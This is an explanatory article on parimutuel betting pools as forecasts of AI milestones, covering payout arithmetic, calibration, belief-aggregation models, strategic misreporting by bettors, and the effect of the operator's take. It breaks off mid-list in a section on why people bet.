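# Parimutuel betting pools as forecasts of AI milestones

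## How does a betting pool produce a probability?

In parimutuel betting, all stakes on an event go into one pot. The operator keeps a cut, and the people who backed the winning outcome divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. The system is used mainly in horse racing, but also in greyhound racing and jai alai, a Basque ball game. The odds depend on how bettors have spread their money, so nobody has to set them. That spread can also be read as a forecast. If 40% of the money is on one horse, a reader can take 40% as the crowd's probability that the horse will win.

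The arithmetic is the same for any event with a known list of outcomes and a clear result, so a pool could also take bets on AI milestones. An AI milestone is a defined event in AI progress, such as a model passing a stated test by a stated date. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date means little unless the target is operationally defined. A pool on "human-level AI by 2029", for example, would leave bettors disagreeing about who had won.

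*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes safety frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under which specific dangerous capabilities trigger stricter precautions. A company or regulator that knew the chance of such a capability arriving next year could start preparing in time. Policymakers mostly lack that knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists uncertainty about when certain capabilities will arrive among their key challenges.

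### Origin and present use

The parimutuel system comes from Joseph Oller, an impresario in Paris. According to University of Auckland's *Joseph Oller*, a summary of a 1946 biography, Oller began in 1865 by selling tickets in "blind" pools, where chance decided which horse went with which ticket. In 1867 he let customers pick the horse themselves, apparently because French law forbade pure games of chance. Because customers now chose their horses, the money bet on each horse reflected their opinions about the race.

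Oller usually kept 10% of the pot and made a fortune, until a court convicted him of illegal gambling in the mid-1870s and sent him to prison for 18 days. France let racing clubs run pools again in 1887, banned bookmakers in 1890 and gave the pari-mutuel a firm legal basis in 1891.

*The Wisdom of Crowds in Markets* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) recounts the American history of pool betting, including an early pool on something other than a race. In 1876 the New York operator John Morrissey ran pools on the presidential election between Samuel Tilden and Rutherford Hayes. The result was contested, and some people suspected Morrissey of manipulating the market in Tilden's favour. He cancelled the pools and returned the stakes, minus his commission. The affair encouraged New York and then other states to ban pool betting, which became common again only after Churchill Downs, the home of the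 Kentucky Derby, revived it in 1908. George Julius's calculating machine, first installed in New Zealand in 1913, then let bettors see the odds in close to real time.

Today's pools are large. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, put the yearly turnover of the Japan Racing Association above 2.8 trillion yen, or about $19 billion. The Hong Kong Jockey Club's racing turnover for the 2025-26 season was $18.28 billion, according to TrueNicks' *Hong Kong Jockey Club Reports Increased Handle* (2026).

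### The payout rule

Write τ for the take, the fraction of the pot that the operator keeps, and s for an outcome's pool share, the fraction of all the money that bettors have staked on it. If that outcome happens, each unit staked on it returns

(1 − τ) / s

with the original stake included. The rule is just division: the operator removes the take and splits what is left equally among the winning dollars. In Japan, where the take on bets to win is 20%, Hanyu and colleagues write it as 0.8/s. American takes run from about 15% to 24%, depending on the state and the type of bet.

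Suppose a pool takes bets on the year in which an AI model will first pass a stated test, and no model has passed it before 2027. Bettors can choose 2027, 2028, or "2029 or later". The outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so the last option has to include "never". Including it also lets the operator settle every bet by the end of 2028. Bettors stake $1,000 in all, and the operator takes 20%, leaving $800 for the winners.

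| Test first passed in | Money staked | Pool share | Payout per $1 | Reciprocal of payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $600 | 60% | $1.33 | 0.750 |
| 2028 | $300 | 30% | $2.67 | 0.375 |
| 2029 or later | $100 | 10% | $8.00 | 0.125 |
| Total | $1,000 | 100% | | 1.250 |

Newspapers and tote boards usually print the payouts without the shares. A reader can recover the probabilities by taking the reciprocal of each payout and dividing it by the sum of the reciprocals. Each reciprocal is the probability at which a bet breaks even, so a bet that pays eight for one breaks even if it wins one time in eight. The three reciprocals add up to 1.25 instead of 1 entirely because of the take, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Dividing each by 1.25 gives the pool shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

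A share of the money can be treated as a probability because the outcomes are all equally good bets only when the shares match the true probabilities. If an outcome has true probability p and share s, a dollar on it returns p(1 − τ)/s on average. When every share equals the true probability, that average is 1 − τ for every outcome, or 80 cents here. Now suppose the true chance of 2028 is 40% and the shares are as in the table. A dollar on 2028 would return 0.40 × $2.67 = $1.07 on average, which is a profit even after the take. Anyone who knew this would have a reason to bet on 2028, and the new money would raise its share.

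This argument assumes that enough well-informed, profit-seeking bettors turn up with enough money. Real bettors disagree, some bet for fun, and the take keeps others away. Even so, Freeman and Pennock (2018) note in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that the pool's odds have consistently encoded accurate, well-calibrated forecasts in practice, despite the several theoretical defects they list.

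### Pools compared with other ways to bet

A bookmaker fixes each bettor's odds at the time of the bet, so the bookmaker can lose heavily if the wrong outcome wins. An order-book exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket avoids that risk because it only matches buyers with sellers. Traders post prices for contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. But each buyer needs a seller, so with few traders the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell can be very wide, or one side of the book can be empty. An automated market maker solves this with a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each trade. The best-known formula, from the economist Robin Hanson, keeps the program's losses below a fixed limit, but a sponsor has to cover them.

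The operator of a betting pool bears no risk because it only moves money from losers to winners. A bettor can stake any amount at any time without waiting for a counterparty, which Pennock (2004), in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, calls infinite liquidity for buying. These are serious advantages for a question that may attract only a handful of bettors and no rich sponsor.

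The drawback of this convenience is that bettors do not know their payout when they bet. Suppose someone has bet $10 of the $100 on "2029 or later", and the board shows a payout of $8.00 per dollar. If another $100 arrives on the same outcome just before betting closes, the pot grows to $1,100, the winners' part to $880, and the payout per dollar falls to $880/200 = $4.40. The early bettor gets the same rate as the latecomer and, unlike a trader on an exchange, cannot sell at a profit if good news arrives before the close. Payouts depend only on the final odds, and the interim odds on the board reflect only the money bet so far. Pennock even denies that pool prices before the close reflect current information, since bettors have such good reasons to wait.

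### When a price counts as a forecast

Pool shares always add up to 100%, even if the bettors chose at random. To count as probabilities, the shares also have to match how often the events happen. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 30% of all the events given 30% should happen.

Prices can fail this test even in very liquid markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) checked trades on Kalshi and Polymarket against outcomes, using a dataset of 353 million trades. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week from settlement, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of roughly 83%, because prices on such questions were too close to 50%. (The 83% figure is illustrative and omits one term of Le's correction.) Sports contracts in their last two days were much better calibrated. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found in 23 million sports trades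 on Kalshi that calibration was near perfect in the middle of a contract's life and got sharply worse as the end approached. So good calibration on one subject, at one point before the result, is weak evidence of good calibration on other subjects or at other times. Both studies examined exchange prices rather than pool shares, but there is no obvious reason why pools would avoid the same problem.

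Checking calibration requires many events. To score individual forecasts and then average the scores, researchers mostly use a measure that *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasting. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

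Say the test in the example falls in 2028. The pool had given 60%, 30% and 10%, so its score is

(0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86.

Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a third would have scored 0.67, which is better. Had the test fallen in 2027, the pool would have scored 0.26 and beaten the know-nothing easily. One result therefore says little about the quality of a pool. If its probabilities were exactly right, its score would average 0.54 over many such questions, still ahead of 0.67. (Much recent work on yes-or-no questions counts only the squared error on "yes", which halves the score, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

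The squares are there for a reason. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and the forecaster states f₁, f₂, f₃, the average score works out to

(f₁ − p₁)² + (f₂ − p₂)² + (f₃ − p₃)² + (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²).

The forecaster controls only the first three terms, which are zero when the stated numbers equal the true ones. Exaggerating to look confident or moving towards the middle to look safe makes the expected score worse.

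### Informative prices and correct probabilities

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of almost no use. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would be calibrated and would score 0.42, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored better, at 0.19.

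The opposite case, in which forecasts are informative but exaggerated, matters more for betting. Brier also tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of those below 20%. The high forecasts were badly exaggerated, but rain was still much more likely after a high forecast than after a low one.

In a standard formula that separates the two qualities, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies this formula to forecasts by language models. Resolution measures how well the forecasts distinguish the cases that happen from the cases that don't. Uncertainty comes from the events themselves, and no forecaster can change it. The person who always says 30% has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so their whole score of 0.42 is uncertainty.

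An informative price is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 2027 has become more likely since last month. But a company that has decided to tighten its security once the chance of a dangerous capability passes 50% needs an accurate probability, because it would act by mistake if the pool share were 60% when the actual probability was 45%.

Errors of that size do occur in racing pools, at least in unusual races. Mauboussin and Callahan list the 24 horses that ran in the Belmont Stakes between 1950 and 2026 with a chance of the Triple Crown, having already won the year's two earlier classics. The odds implied an average 61% chance of winning, but only five of the horses (21%) won. The 61% is an average of the raw reciprocals of the odds, which include the take. At New York's present take of 16% on win bets, the average pool share would be nearer 51%, still far above 21%. These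 races draw many casual bettors who want to have backed a Triple Crown winner, and professionals lack the capital to correct the odds. Pools are much more accurate in ordinary races, apart from a milder and very persistent pattern called the favourite-longshot bias, in which longshots win less often than their odds imply.

A price that is informative but systematically wrong can be corrected. Le fitted a curve to the past prices and outcomes of political contracts, and this curve converts a price of 70 cents into a probability of 83%. Le had 6,609 political markets available for the fit on Kalshi alone.

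## Whose beliefs does the pool price reflect?

A pool share of 60% can come from very different sets of beliefs. Every bettor might think the chance is 60%, or people certain the event will happen might own 60% of the money and people certain it won't might own the rest. How bettors turn their beliefs into stakes determines whether the share is some kind of average belief, as the phrase "the crowd's probability" suggests. To isolate that question, most of the theory ignores the take and treats each bettor's beliefs as fixed, so bettors learn nothing from each other's bets.

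### Bettors who back the best value

*Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, 1959) introduced the standard model. Each bettor has a fixed budget and spends all of it on whatever offers the best expected return. If the operator takes no cut, that is the outcome with the highest p/s, where p is the bettor's own probability for the outcome and s is its share of the pool. The bets and the shares depend on each other, but Eisenberg and Gale proved that there is always exactly one set of shares at which no bettor wants to move any money.

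Suppose two bettors with $100 each bet on whether an AI model will pass a stated test next year. The first gives it a 90% chance and puts everything on yes. The second gives it a 60% chance. If the second bettor put everything on no, yes would hold 50% of the pool and look cheap to someone who believes 60%. So the second bettor moves $20 to yes, at which point it no longer looks cheap. Yes now holds $120 of the $200, or 60%, and the second bettor expects to get back exactly a dollar for each dollar bet on either side.

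If the first bettor's belief then rises from 90% to 99%, the price stays at 60%, because that bettor's whole $100 was already on yes. The mean of the two beliefs, however, rises from 75% to 79.5%. Freeman and Pennock note that Eisenberg and Gale themselves pointed out the flaw that the odds sometimes do not depend at all on some bettors' beliefs.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) proved in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* that, with two outcomes and n bettors with equal budgets, an outcome's share of the pool is the median of the n beliefs together with the n − 1 evenly spaced numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. With two bettors, the only extra number is 50%, so beliefs of 90% and 60% give a share of 60%. Beliefs of 90% and 30% would give a share of 50%, which neither bettor believes and which reflects only that the two sides had the same amount of money.

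With more outcomes the shares are harder to find, and Eisenberg and Gale's method is to maximise a certain sum. Think of each outcome as a ticket that pays the whole pot if the outcome happens, and let the bettors own fractions of the tickets. Write bᵢ for bettor i's part of all the money, pᵢⱼ for the probability that bettor i gives outcome j, and xᵢⱼ for the fraction of ticket j that bettor i owns. The bettor's expected winnings, as a fraction of the pot, are

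Eᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

and the right division of the tickets is the one that maximises

Σᵢ bᵢ log Eᵢ.

Giving bettor i slightly more of ticket j raises the sum at the rate bᵢpᵢⱼ/Eᵢ. At the maximum, all owners of ticket j have the same rate and nobody else has a higher one, because otherwise moving a little of the ticket to another bettor would raise the sum. That common rate is the pool share sⱼ. Rearranging sⱼ = bᵢpᵢⱼ/Eᵢ gives pᵢⱼ/sⱼ = Eᵢ/bᵢ for every outcome that bettor i backs, and the ratio pᵢⱼ/sⱼ is no higher for the other outcomes, so all bettors hold only their best-value bets. Bettor i's tickets cost Σⱼ sⱼxᵢⱼ, which equals the bettor's budget bᵢ. The shares are unique because the logarithm curves downwards, so only one set of expected winnings can reach the maximum.

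In *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, Patz and Picur (1975) worked through a case with three equally rich bettors and three horses. They found even this case awkward to solve by hand, so they wrote a computer simulation of the betting.

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor A's belief | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bettor B's belief | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
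| Bettor C's belief | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean belief | 61.7% | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| Pool share | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

In one example, bettors A, B and C each have $100. B bets it all on horse 1, and C splits it equally between horses 1 and 3. A thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win but bets all $100 on horse 2, because it pays $3 per dollar while horse 1 pays only $2. Horse 1 gets 50% of the pool, which is the lowest probability that any of the three bettors gives it.

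Real bettors may reach the Eisenberg-Gale shares by reacting to the odds, without solving an optimisation problem. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, modelled bettors who arrive one at a time, each drawn at random from a large population. Each bettor looks at the current shares and puts $1 on the horse with the highest p/s. Brown and Lin proved that the shares converge with probability 1 to the Eisenberg-Gale shares for that population. Roughly, when a horse has more than its equilibrium share, fewer new arrivals find it good value, so its share tends to fall.

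This result is more reassuring for a big pool with steady betting than for a thin one, because the theorem concerns an infinite sequence of bettors and doesn't limit how far off the shares might be after thirty bets. The bettors in the model also treat the current odds as final, although later bets can change them.

### A large crowd that disagrees

The economist Mukhtar Ali had already worked out in 1977 what happens when a very large number of such bettors, all with equal stakes, bet on two outcomes. Let F(s) be the fraction of bettors whose belief in the event is below s. At a yes share of s, everyone with a higher belief backs yes and everyone with a lower one backs no. The money on yes is therefore a fraction 1 − F(s) of the pot. But that fraction is the yes share, so s has to satisfy

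1 − F(s) = s.

The pool price is the value of s at which the fraction of bettors with beliefs above s equals s. As s rises from 0 to 1, that fraction falls from 1 to 0, so the two are equal at only one value. The price is therefore a quantile of the bettors' beliefs. If the price is 70%, for example, 70% of the bettors believe the probability is higher than 70%.

Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, with a mean of 80%. The fraction of bettors whose belief is above the price s is (1 − s)/0.4, and setting this equal to s gives s = 1/1.4, or 71.4%. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026), a lecture that explains Ali's model, shows why the price cannot settle at the mean in a case like this. At 80%, half the bettors would find yes too expensive and bet on no. That would put half the money on each side, making the price 50%.

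The gap between the pool price and the mean belief depends on how much people disagree. If beliefs are spread evenly over a distance σ on either side of their mean m, Whelan's formulas give a price of (m + σ)/(1 + 2σ). Beliefs from 75% to 85% have a mean of 80% but produce a price of 77.3%. For an unlikely event, the price is above the mean. Beliefs from 0% to 40% have a mean of 20% and produce a price of 28.6%. The gap disappears when the mean is 50%.

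So disagreement alone can produce the favourite-longshot bias. Even if the crowd is exactly right on average and no one in it likes risk, favourites can still win more often than their shares imply. Brown and Lin found the same bias in computed examples with more horses. In one, mean beliefs of 38%, 38%, 12% and 12% gave shares of 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. But some lopsided distributions of belief produced the reverse, such as one where a mean of 52% gave a share of 53%.

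### Bettors who spread their money

All the bettors so far are risk-neutral. They care only about expected winnings and will put their last dollar on a bet that is slightly better than the alternative. A more cautious person would spread the money across several bets. The usual model of this caution is logarithmic utility, in which people value their wealth by its logarithm. Doubling your money is then equally valuable whether you are rich or poor, and losing all of it is infinitely bad.

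Suppose a bettor with log utility puts a fraction fⱼ of budget b on each outcome j. If j happens and there is no take, the bettor ends up with b·fⱼ/sⱼ. Treating the shares as given, expected utility is

Σⱼ pⱼ log(b·fⱼ/sⱼ) = log b + Σⱼ pⱼ log fⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ log sⱼ.

Only the middle term depends on how the bettor splits the money. At the best split, moving a cent from one outcome to another makes no difference, so pⱼ/fⱼ is the same for all outcomes. Both the p's and the f's add up to 1, so fⱼ = pⱼ. The bettor therefore divides the budget in proportion to the probabilities and can ignore the odds. When everyone's bets are added up, the share of outcome j is Σᵢ bᵢpᵢⱼ, the mean belief weighted by budget.

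In the earlier example, the person who believes 90% now puts $90 on yes and $10 on no, while the other puts $60 on yes and $40 on no. The yes share is $150/$200, or 75%. If the first person's belief rises to 99%, the yes share rises to 79.5%, as one would hope.

*Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 1997) studies traders who have constant absolute risk aversion instead of log utility, so their willingness to risk a given sum doesn't depend on how rich they are. The price is then a normalised geometric mean of their beliefs, with more weight on those who tolerate more risk. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the beliefs of 90% and 60% correspond to odds of 9 and 1.5. If the two traders are equally tolerant of risk, the market's odds are √(9 × 1.5) = 3.67, a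 probability of 78.6%.

| Attitude to risk | Price when beliefs are 90% and 60% | Price when beliefs are 99% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, fixed budgets | 60% | 60% |
| Log utility | 75% | 79.5% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 78.6% | 92.4% |

The two people hold the same beliefs in every row, but the price in the last column ranges from 60% to 92.4%. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell which row applies.

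### The dispute over mean beliefs

This became a matter of dispute when prediction markets grew popular and researchers started describing their prices as market probabilities. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that nobody had given a precise argument for doing so. He modeled risk-neutral traders with limited budgets and independently derived Ali's equation, this time for an exchange.

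Manski then calculated that at a price of s, the mean belief could lie anywhere between s² and 2s − s². For a price of 50%, this is a range from 25% to 75%. The mean is close to 25% if half the traders believe the probability is slightly above 50% and the other half are sure that the event won't happen. It is close to 75% if half are sure that the event will happen and the rest believe the probability is slightly below 50%. The range gets narrower near 0 and 1, so Manski considers extreme prices more informative. That's true in percentage points, but it doesn't help much if someone is worried about an unlikely disaster, because a price of 10% is compatible with a mean belief anywhere between 1% and 19%.

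Manski showed that learning from the price does not necessarily fix this. If each trader's belief moves part of the way towards the price but stays on the same side of it, everyone makes the same trades as before and the price does not change.

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to an earlier version of Manski's paper. They derived the log-utility result and then computed prices for other degrees of risk aversion. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief, except with risk-neutral traders, for whom the gap was larger. Doubling the range increased the gaps, but they stayed small at standard levels of risk aversion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought Manski had picked the worst case. Gjerstad (2004) started from the puzzle of why these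 markets often predict very well and reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also obtained 1.4 million answers from four seasons of Probability Football, a free contest that asked players for the probability of victory in every National Football League game. They compared these answers with real-money exchange prices for the games. The prices were close to the mean and median beliefs, and where they differed, the prices were further from 50%. Risk-neutral traders would have produced prices closer to 50% than those beliefs. The model that fitted best assumed traders considerably more cautious than log utility implies. In a second dataset, on whether the stock market would rise by at least 10% in a year, people disagreed far more (the standard deviation of their answers was 25 percentage points), and a model close to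 log utility fitted best.

This is decent evidence against Manski's model as a description of exchanges. It is only indirect evidence about traders' beliefs, because the contest players and survey respondents were not the traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also dropped the roughly 40% of players in the football contest who often answered 0 or 1, since these players seemed to be gambling for a prize instead of stating what they believed.

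It is less clear whether the finding carries over to pools, because log utility applies to a person's whole wealth. Someone with $50,000 who can stake at most $100 has almost no reason to be cautious, and would put the full $100 on the side that looked better unless their belief nearly matched the price. A pool with low limits on stakes might therefore behave more like Ali's model than like an exchange. A racegoer with $20 to spend on one horse is probably also closer to Ali's bettor than to someone who divides their wealth among all the runners.

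In the final version of his paper, Manski acknowledges the log-utility result but still concludes that in general the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable near 0 or 1 when opinions are very spread out, so the two sides disagree less about the theory than about which cases are typical. The choice of model would matter a lot more for an AI milestone to which some informed people assign 5% and others 80% than for a football game, where most people's estimates are fairly close together.

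### Repeated betting moves money to accurate bettors

A budget-weighted mean is a good forecast only if the bettors with the most money are well informed. One argument that they eventually will be relies on the log-utility rule, which gamblers call Kelly betting. It appeals to them because it makes wealth grow faster in the long run than any other strategy.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies what happens when Kelly bettors bet against each other repeatedly. In the example of the two people who believe 90% and 60%, each has $100 and the price is 75%. If the event happens, the first gets back $90/0.75 = $120 and the second $60/0.75 = $80. If it doesn't happen, they get $40 and $160. When they bet on another question and again believe 90% and 60%, the price will be 78% if the first event happened and 66% if it did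 not. The price changes, even though their beliefs haven't, because the first bet moved money from one to the other.

Bayes' rule gives these same numbers to someone who initially thinks the two bettors are equally likely to be right. A bettor's share of the total wealth corresponds to the probability that this bettor is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such bettors with random, fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 50%. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds so far in which the event had happened.

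They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. It uses log loss, a penalty defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a bettor starts with a fraction w of all the wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds that bettor's by at most ln(1/w). With 100 equally rich bettors, the market's total log loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, higher than the best bettor's, however many questions there are.

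A total of 4.6 is trivial over a thousand questions but not over ten, where someone who says 50% every time loses only 6.9, or 0.69 per question. Racetracks settle bets many times a day, but a pool on AI milestones might settle a few a year, so money would move to the best forecasters slowly. The theorem also requires no take and no new money. At a real track, casual bettors can lose their budget one weekend and come back with another from their next pay cheque.

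To limit risk, many Kelly bettors stake only a fraction λ of the full Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)s, where p is the bettor's own belief and s is the price. The price is then a mean of bettors' beliefs, weighted by both wealth and confidence. In simulations with λ = 0.2, the price still fluctuated with recent results after 150 rounds, when the actual frequency had nearly settled.

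### Bettors who misstate their beliefs

The Eisenberg-Gale model can also serve as the rules for a pool. In what Freeman and Pennock call the parimutuel consensus mechanism, each bettor states a maximum stake and their probabilities, and a proxy program bets for them. The proxies move the money around until none of them can find a better bet. Bettors don't have to watch the odds, but they might not report their true probabilities.

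Bettors can sometimes do better by lying about their beliefs. In Freeman and Pennock's example, three people with $1 each believe in an event at 40%, 66.7% and 80%. If all are honest, the price is 66.7%, which matches the second person's belief, so that person expects no profit. If the second person instead claims to believe 60%, the proxy puts only 50 cents of their money on yes and the price drops to 60%. The person then pays 60 cents for a bet they think is worth 66.7 cents, and expects a profit of about 5.6 cents on the 50 cents staked.

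Freeman and Pennock defend the mechanism by listing what it does achieve:

- Honest bettors never expect to lose money.
- The operator pays out exactly what it takes in.
- The bettors have no mutually attractive side bets left to make.
- Payouts don't depend on who the bettors are.
- Splitting a stake among several accounts gains nothing.
- No bettor would rather have somebody else's affordable bet.

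They proved that no other mechanism has all six properties, as long as the people with the most extreme beliefs don't hold too much of the money. In simulations with realistic differences in wealth, this condition held more than 99.97% of the time. Earlier work by Freeman, Pennock and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan had shown that no mechanism can combine the first three with a guarantee that honest betting is always a bettor's best strategy. Wagering rules based on scoring can give this guarantee, but they leave some possible bets unmade.

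Strategic lying looks like a fairly minor problem unless the pool is tiny. Freeman and Pennock took forecasts of 1,643 football games from a contest with between 64 and 1,574 entrants per game and gave the entrants made-up stakes. When wealth was very unequal, 55 of the 82,150 bettors they checked (0.07%) could have gained by misreporting, and these had stakes averaging 119 times the mean. Nobody could gain when stakes were equal. The share of bettors who could gain was larger in smaller pools, at about 10% in pools of 10 people and fewer than 2% in pools of 50. Even these figures assume that the liar knows everybody else's report, and a wrong guess can leave the liar with a bad bet. The larger problem is that the price can fail to reflect a strong belief even when everyone is honest, as it did when the bettor at 90% moved to 99%.

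Chambers and colleagues showed that asking people for their probabilities and taking the mean can produce the same number as the betting pool. In their model, a group averages its members' stated beliefs and invests its common funds based on that average. The members all have log utility and want the group to do well, but they disagree about what is likely and know each other's views. If two members believe 90% and 60%, the first says 100% to pull the average up, and the second says 20% to pull it down. The average is 60%, the same as the risk-neutral pool price, and the second member's answer of 20% matches the $20 out of $100 that the second bettor put on yes.

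## What does the take do to the forecast?

Most of the models so far left out the take, which is the operator's cut of the pool. Including it doesn't change the pool shares a reader calculates from the payouts, because it cancels in the conversion. The shares of 60%, 30% and 10% in the earlier example would be the same at a take of 5% or 50%, provided people made the same bets.

Rounding is a small exception. Racetracks have traditionally rounded payouts down and kept the difference, called breakage. In a Daily Racing Form example, a bettor with a calculated payout of $5.48 would receive $5.40. The New York Racing Association has paid to the penny since 1 September 2025. Eight cents is 1.5% of $5.48 but a much smaller fraction of a longshot's payout, so calculating shares of the pool from rounded payouts slightly overstates the favourites' shares.

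More seriously, the take changes which bets people make. When the take is high, correcting a price is profitable only if the price is very wrong.

### The range of beliefs at which nobody bets

Suppose a pool takes bets on yes or no, and yes has a share of s. Consider a bettor who cares only about money and whose stake is too small to move the odds. If this bettor gives yes a probability of p, a dollar on yes returns p(1 − τ)/s on average, which is more than a dollar only if

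p > s/(1 − τ).

A dollar on no returns (1 − p)(1 − τ)/(1 − s), which is more than a dollar only if

p < (s − τ)/(1 − τ).

With a yes share of 30% and a take of 20%, a bettor expects to profit from backing yes only if they think the probability is above 37.5%, and from backing no only if they think it is below 12.5%. Someone whose estimate lies between these two limits expects to lose money on either side. If all well-informed people think the probability is 15%, half the pool's figure, none of them has a financial reason to bet and the yes share stays at 30%.

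The limits are τ/(1 − τ) apart, or 25 percentage points at a take of 20%. This distance is the same for every share, except where the range is cut off at 0% or 100%.

| Pool share of yes | No-bet range, 2% take | No-bet range, 10% take | No-bet range, 20% take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% to 10.2% | 0% to 11.1% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% to 30.6% | 22.2% to 33.3% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 50% | 49.0% to 51.0% | 44.4% to 55.6% | 37.5% to 62.5% |

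When the yes share is small, the range of probabilities at which neither bet is profitable extends much further below the share than above it. A longshot can therefore be badly overpriced without anyone having a reason to bet against it. At a yes share of 10% and a take of 20%, a winning $1 bet on no returns only 0.8/0.9 dollars, or about 89 cents, so even someone certain that the event would not happen would lose money by betting on no. An unlikely disaster could therefore have a 10% share even if every informed person thought it impossible.

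In the middle of the scale, the range is wide enough to affect decisions. For example, a company might tighten its security once the chance of a dangerous capability passes 50%. A pool with a 20% take could stay at 55% even if every informed person believed the chance was 45%. With a 2% take, the same people would have reason to bet on no until the pool's forecast fell to about 46%.

How many people stay out depends on how much they disagree. In Whelan's model, with beliefs spread evenly over a distance σ on either side of their mean, the fraction of people who bet is

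1 − τ/(2σ(1 − τ)).

The subtracted term is the width of the no-bet range divided by the width of the range of beliefs. If beliefs run from 60% to 100% and the take is 20%, the no-bet range covers 25 of those 40 points, so 37.5% of people bet. If beliefs covered 25 points or fewer, nobody would bet.

In Whelan's model, the take does not change the price. When beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, the price is 71.4% with or without a 20% take, even though with the take only people whose beliefs are above 89.3% or below 64.3% still bet. The price stays the same because betting falls by the same proportion on both sides. This depends on beliefs being evenly spread, so it may not hold in general. But it shows that a high take can keep most of a crowd from betting without biasing the price any further. A take makes the forecast worse when it keeps out the particular people who know the price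 is wrong.

### What racing pools charge

Racing takes are high enough to make these ranges wide. Keeneland's *Betting Details* lists higher takes at the Kentucky racecourse for the exacta (the first two horses in order) and the trifecta (the first three) than for a bet to win, though the take on the daily double, a bet on the winners of two races, is only 15%. Such bets have hundreds of possible outcomes with tiny shares, so it is more natural to measure the gap between belief and share as a fraction of the share. The gap needed to make a bet worthwhile is again τ/(1 − τ). At a 20% take this is 25%, so an outcome with a share of 2% is worth backing only if the bettor thinks its probability is above 2.5%.

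| Pool | Take | Margin a belief needs over the share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeneland, win | 16% | 19% |
| Keeneland, exacta | 19.5% | 24% |
| Keeneland, trifecta | 22% | 28% |
| Japan Racing Association, win | 20% | 25% |
| Monmouth Park, pick 3, before the 2026 cut | 25% | 33% |
| Monmouth Park, pick 3, 2026 season | 15% | 18% |

Monmouth Park, a track in New Jersey, announced that for its 2026 season it would lower its take on pick 3 bets, which are bets on the winners of three races. It also planned to lower its take on daily doubles from 19% to 15%. Both cuts were subject to approval by the state's racing commission.

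Regular bettors care about much smaller changes. When Keeneland once raised its take on win bets from 16% to 17.5%, a payout of $10 became $9.80, and according to the Daily Racing Form the horseplayers were incensed. (The win take has since gone back to 16%.)

Whelan calculated that, with realistic disagreement among bettors, an operator earns the most with a take above 10%. A sponsor who wanted a good forecast would choose a much lower take, or even add money to the pool.

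### Why anyone bets at all

In Whelan's model, sensible people bet even when bettors as a group get back only 80 cents on the dollar, because they disagree and each trusts their own opinion. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) studies people who are less willing to bet. They start with the same beliefs, receive different private information and understand that the others have information too. Each can bet one unit on an outcome or abstain.

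Besides money, betting gives each of them a fixed benefit u for every unit staked. If u is 0.25, a dollar bet provides 25 cents' worth of fun. The benefit can also come from hedging. A company that would lose business if an AI model passed a certain test might accept poor odds on that event, because the winnings would arrive when it needed them. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that participation depends on how u compares with the take:

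- If u is no higher than τ, nobody bets.
- If u is above τ but below a critical value, only people with strong private beliefs bet.
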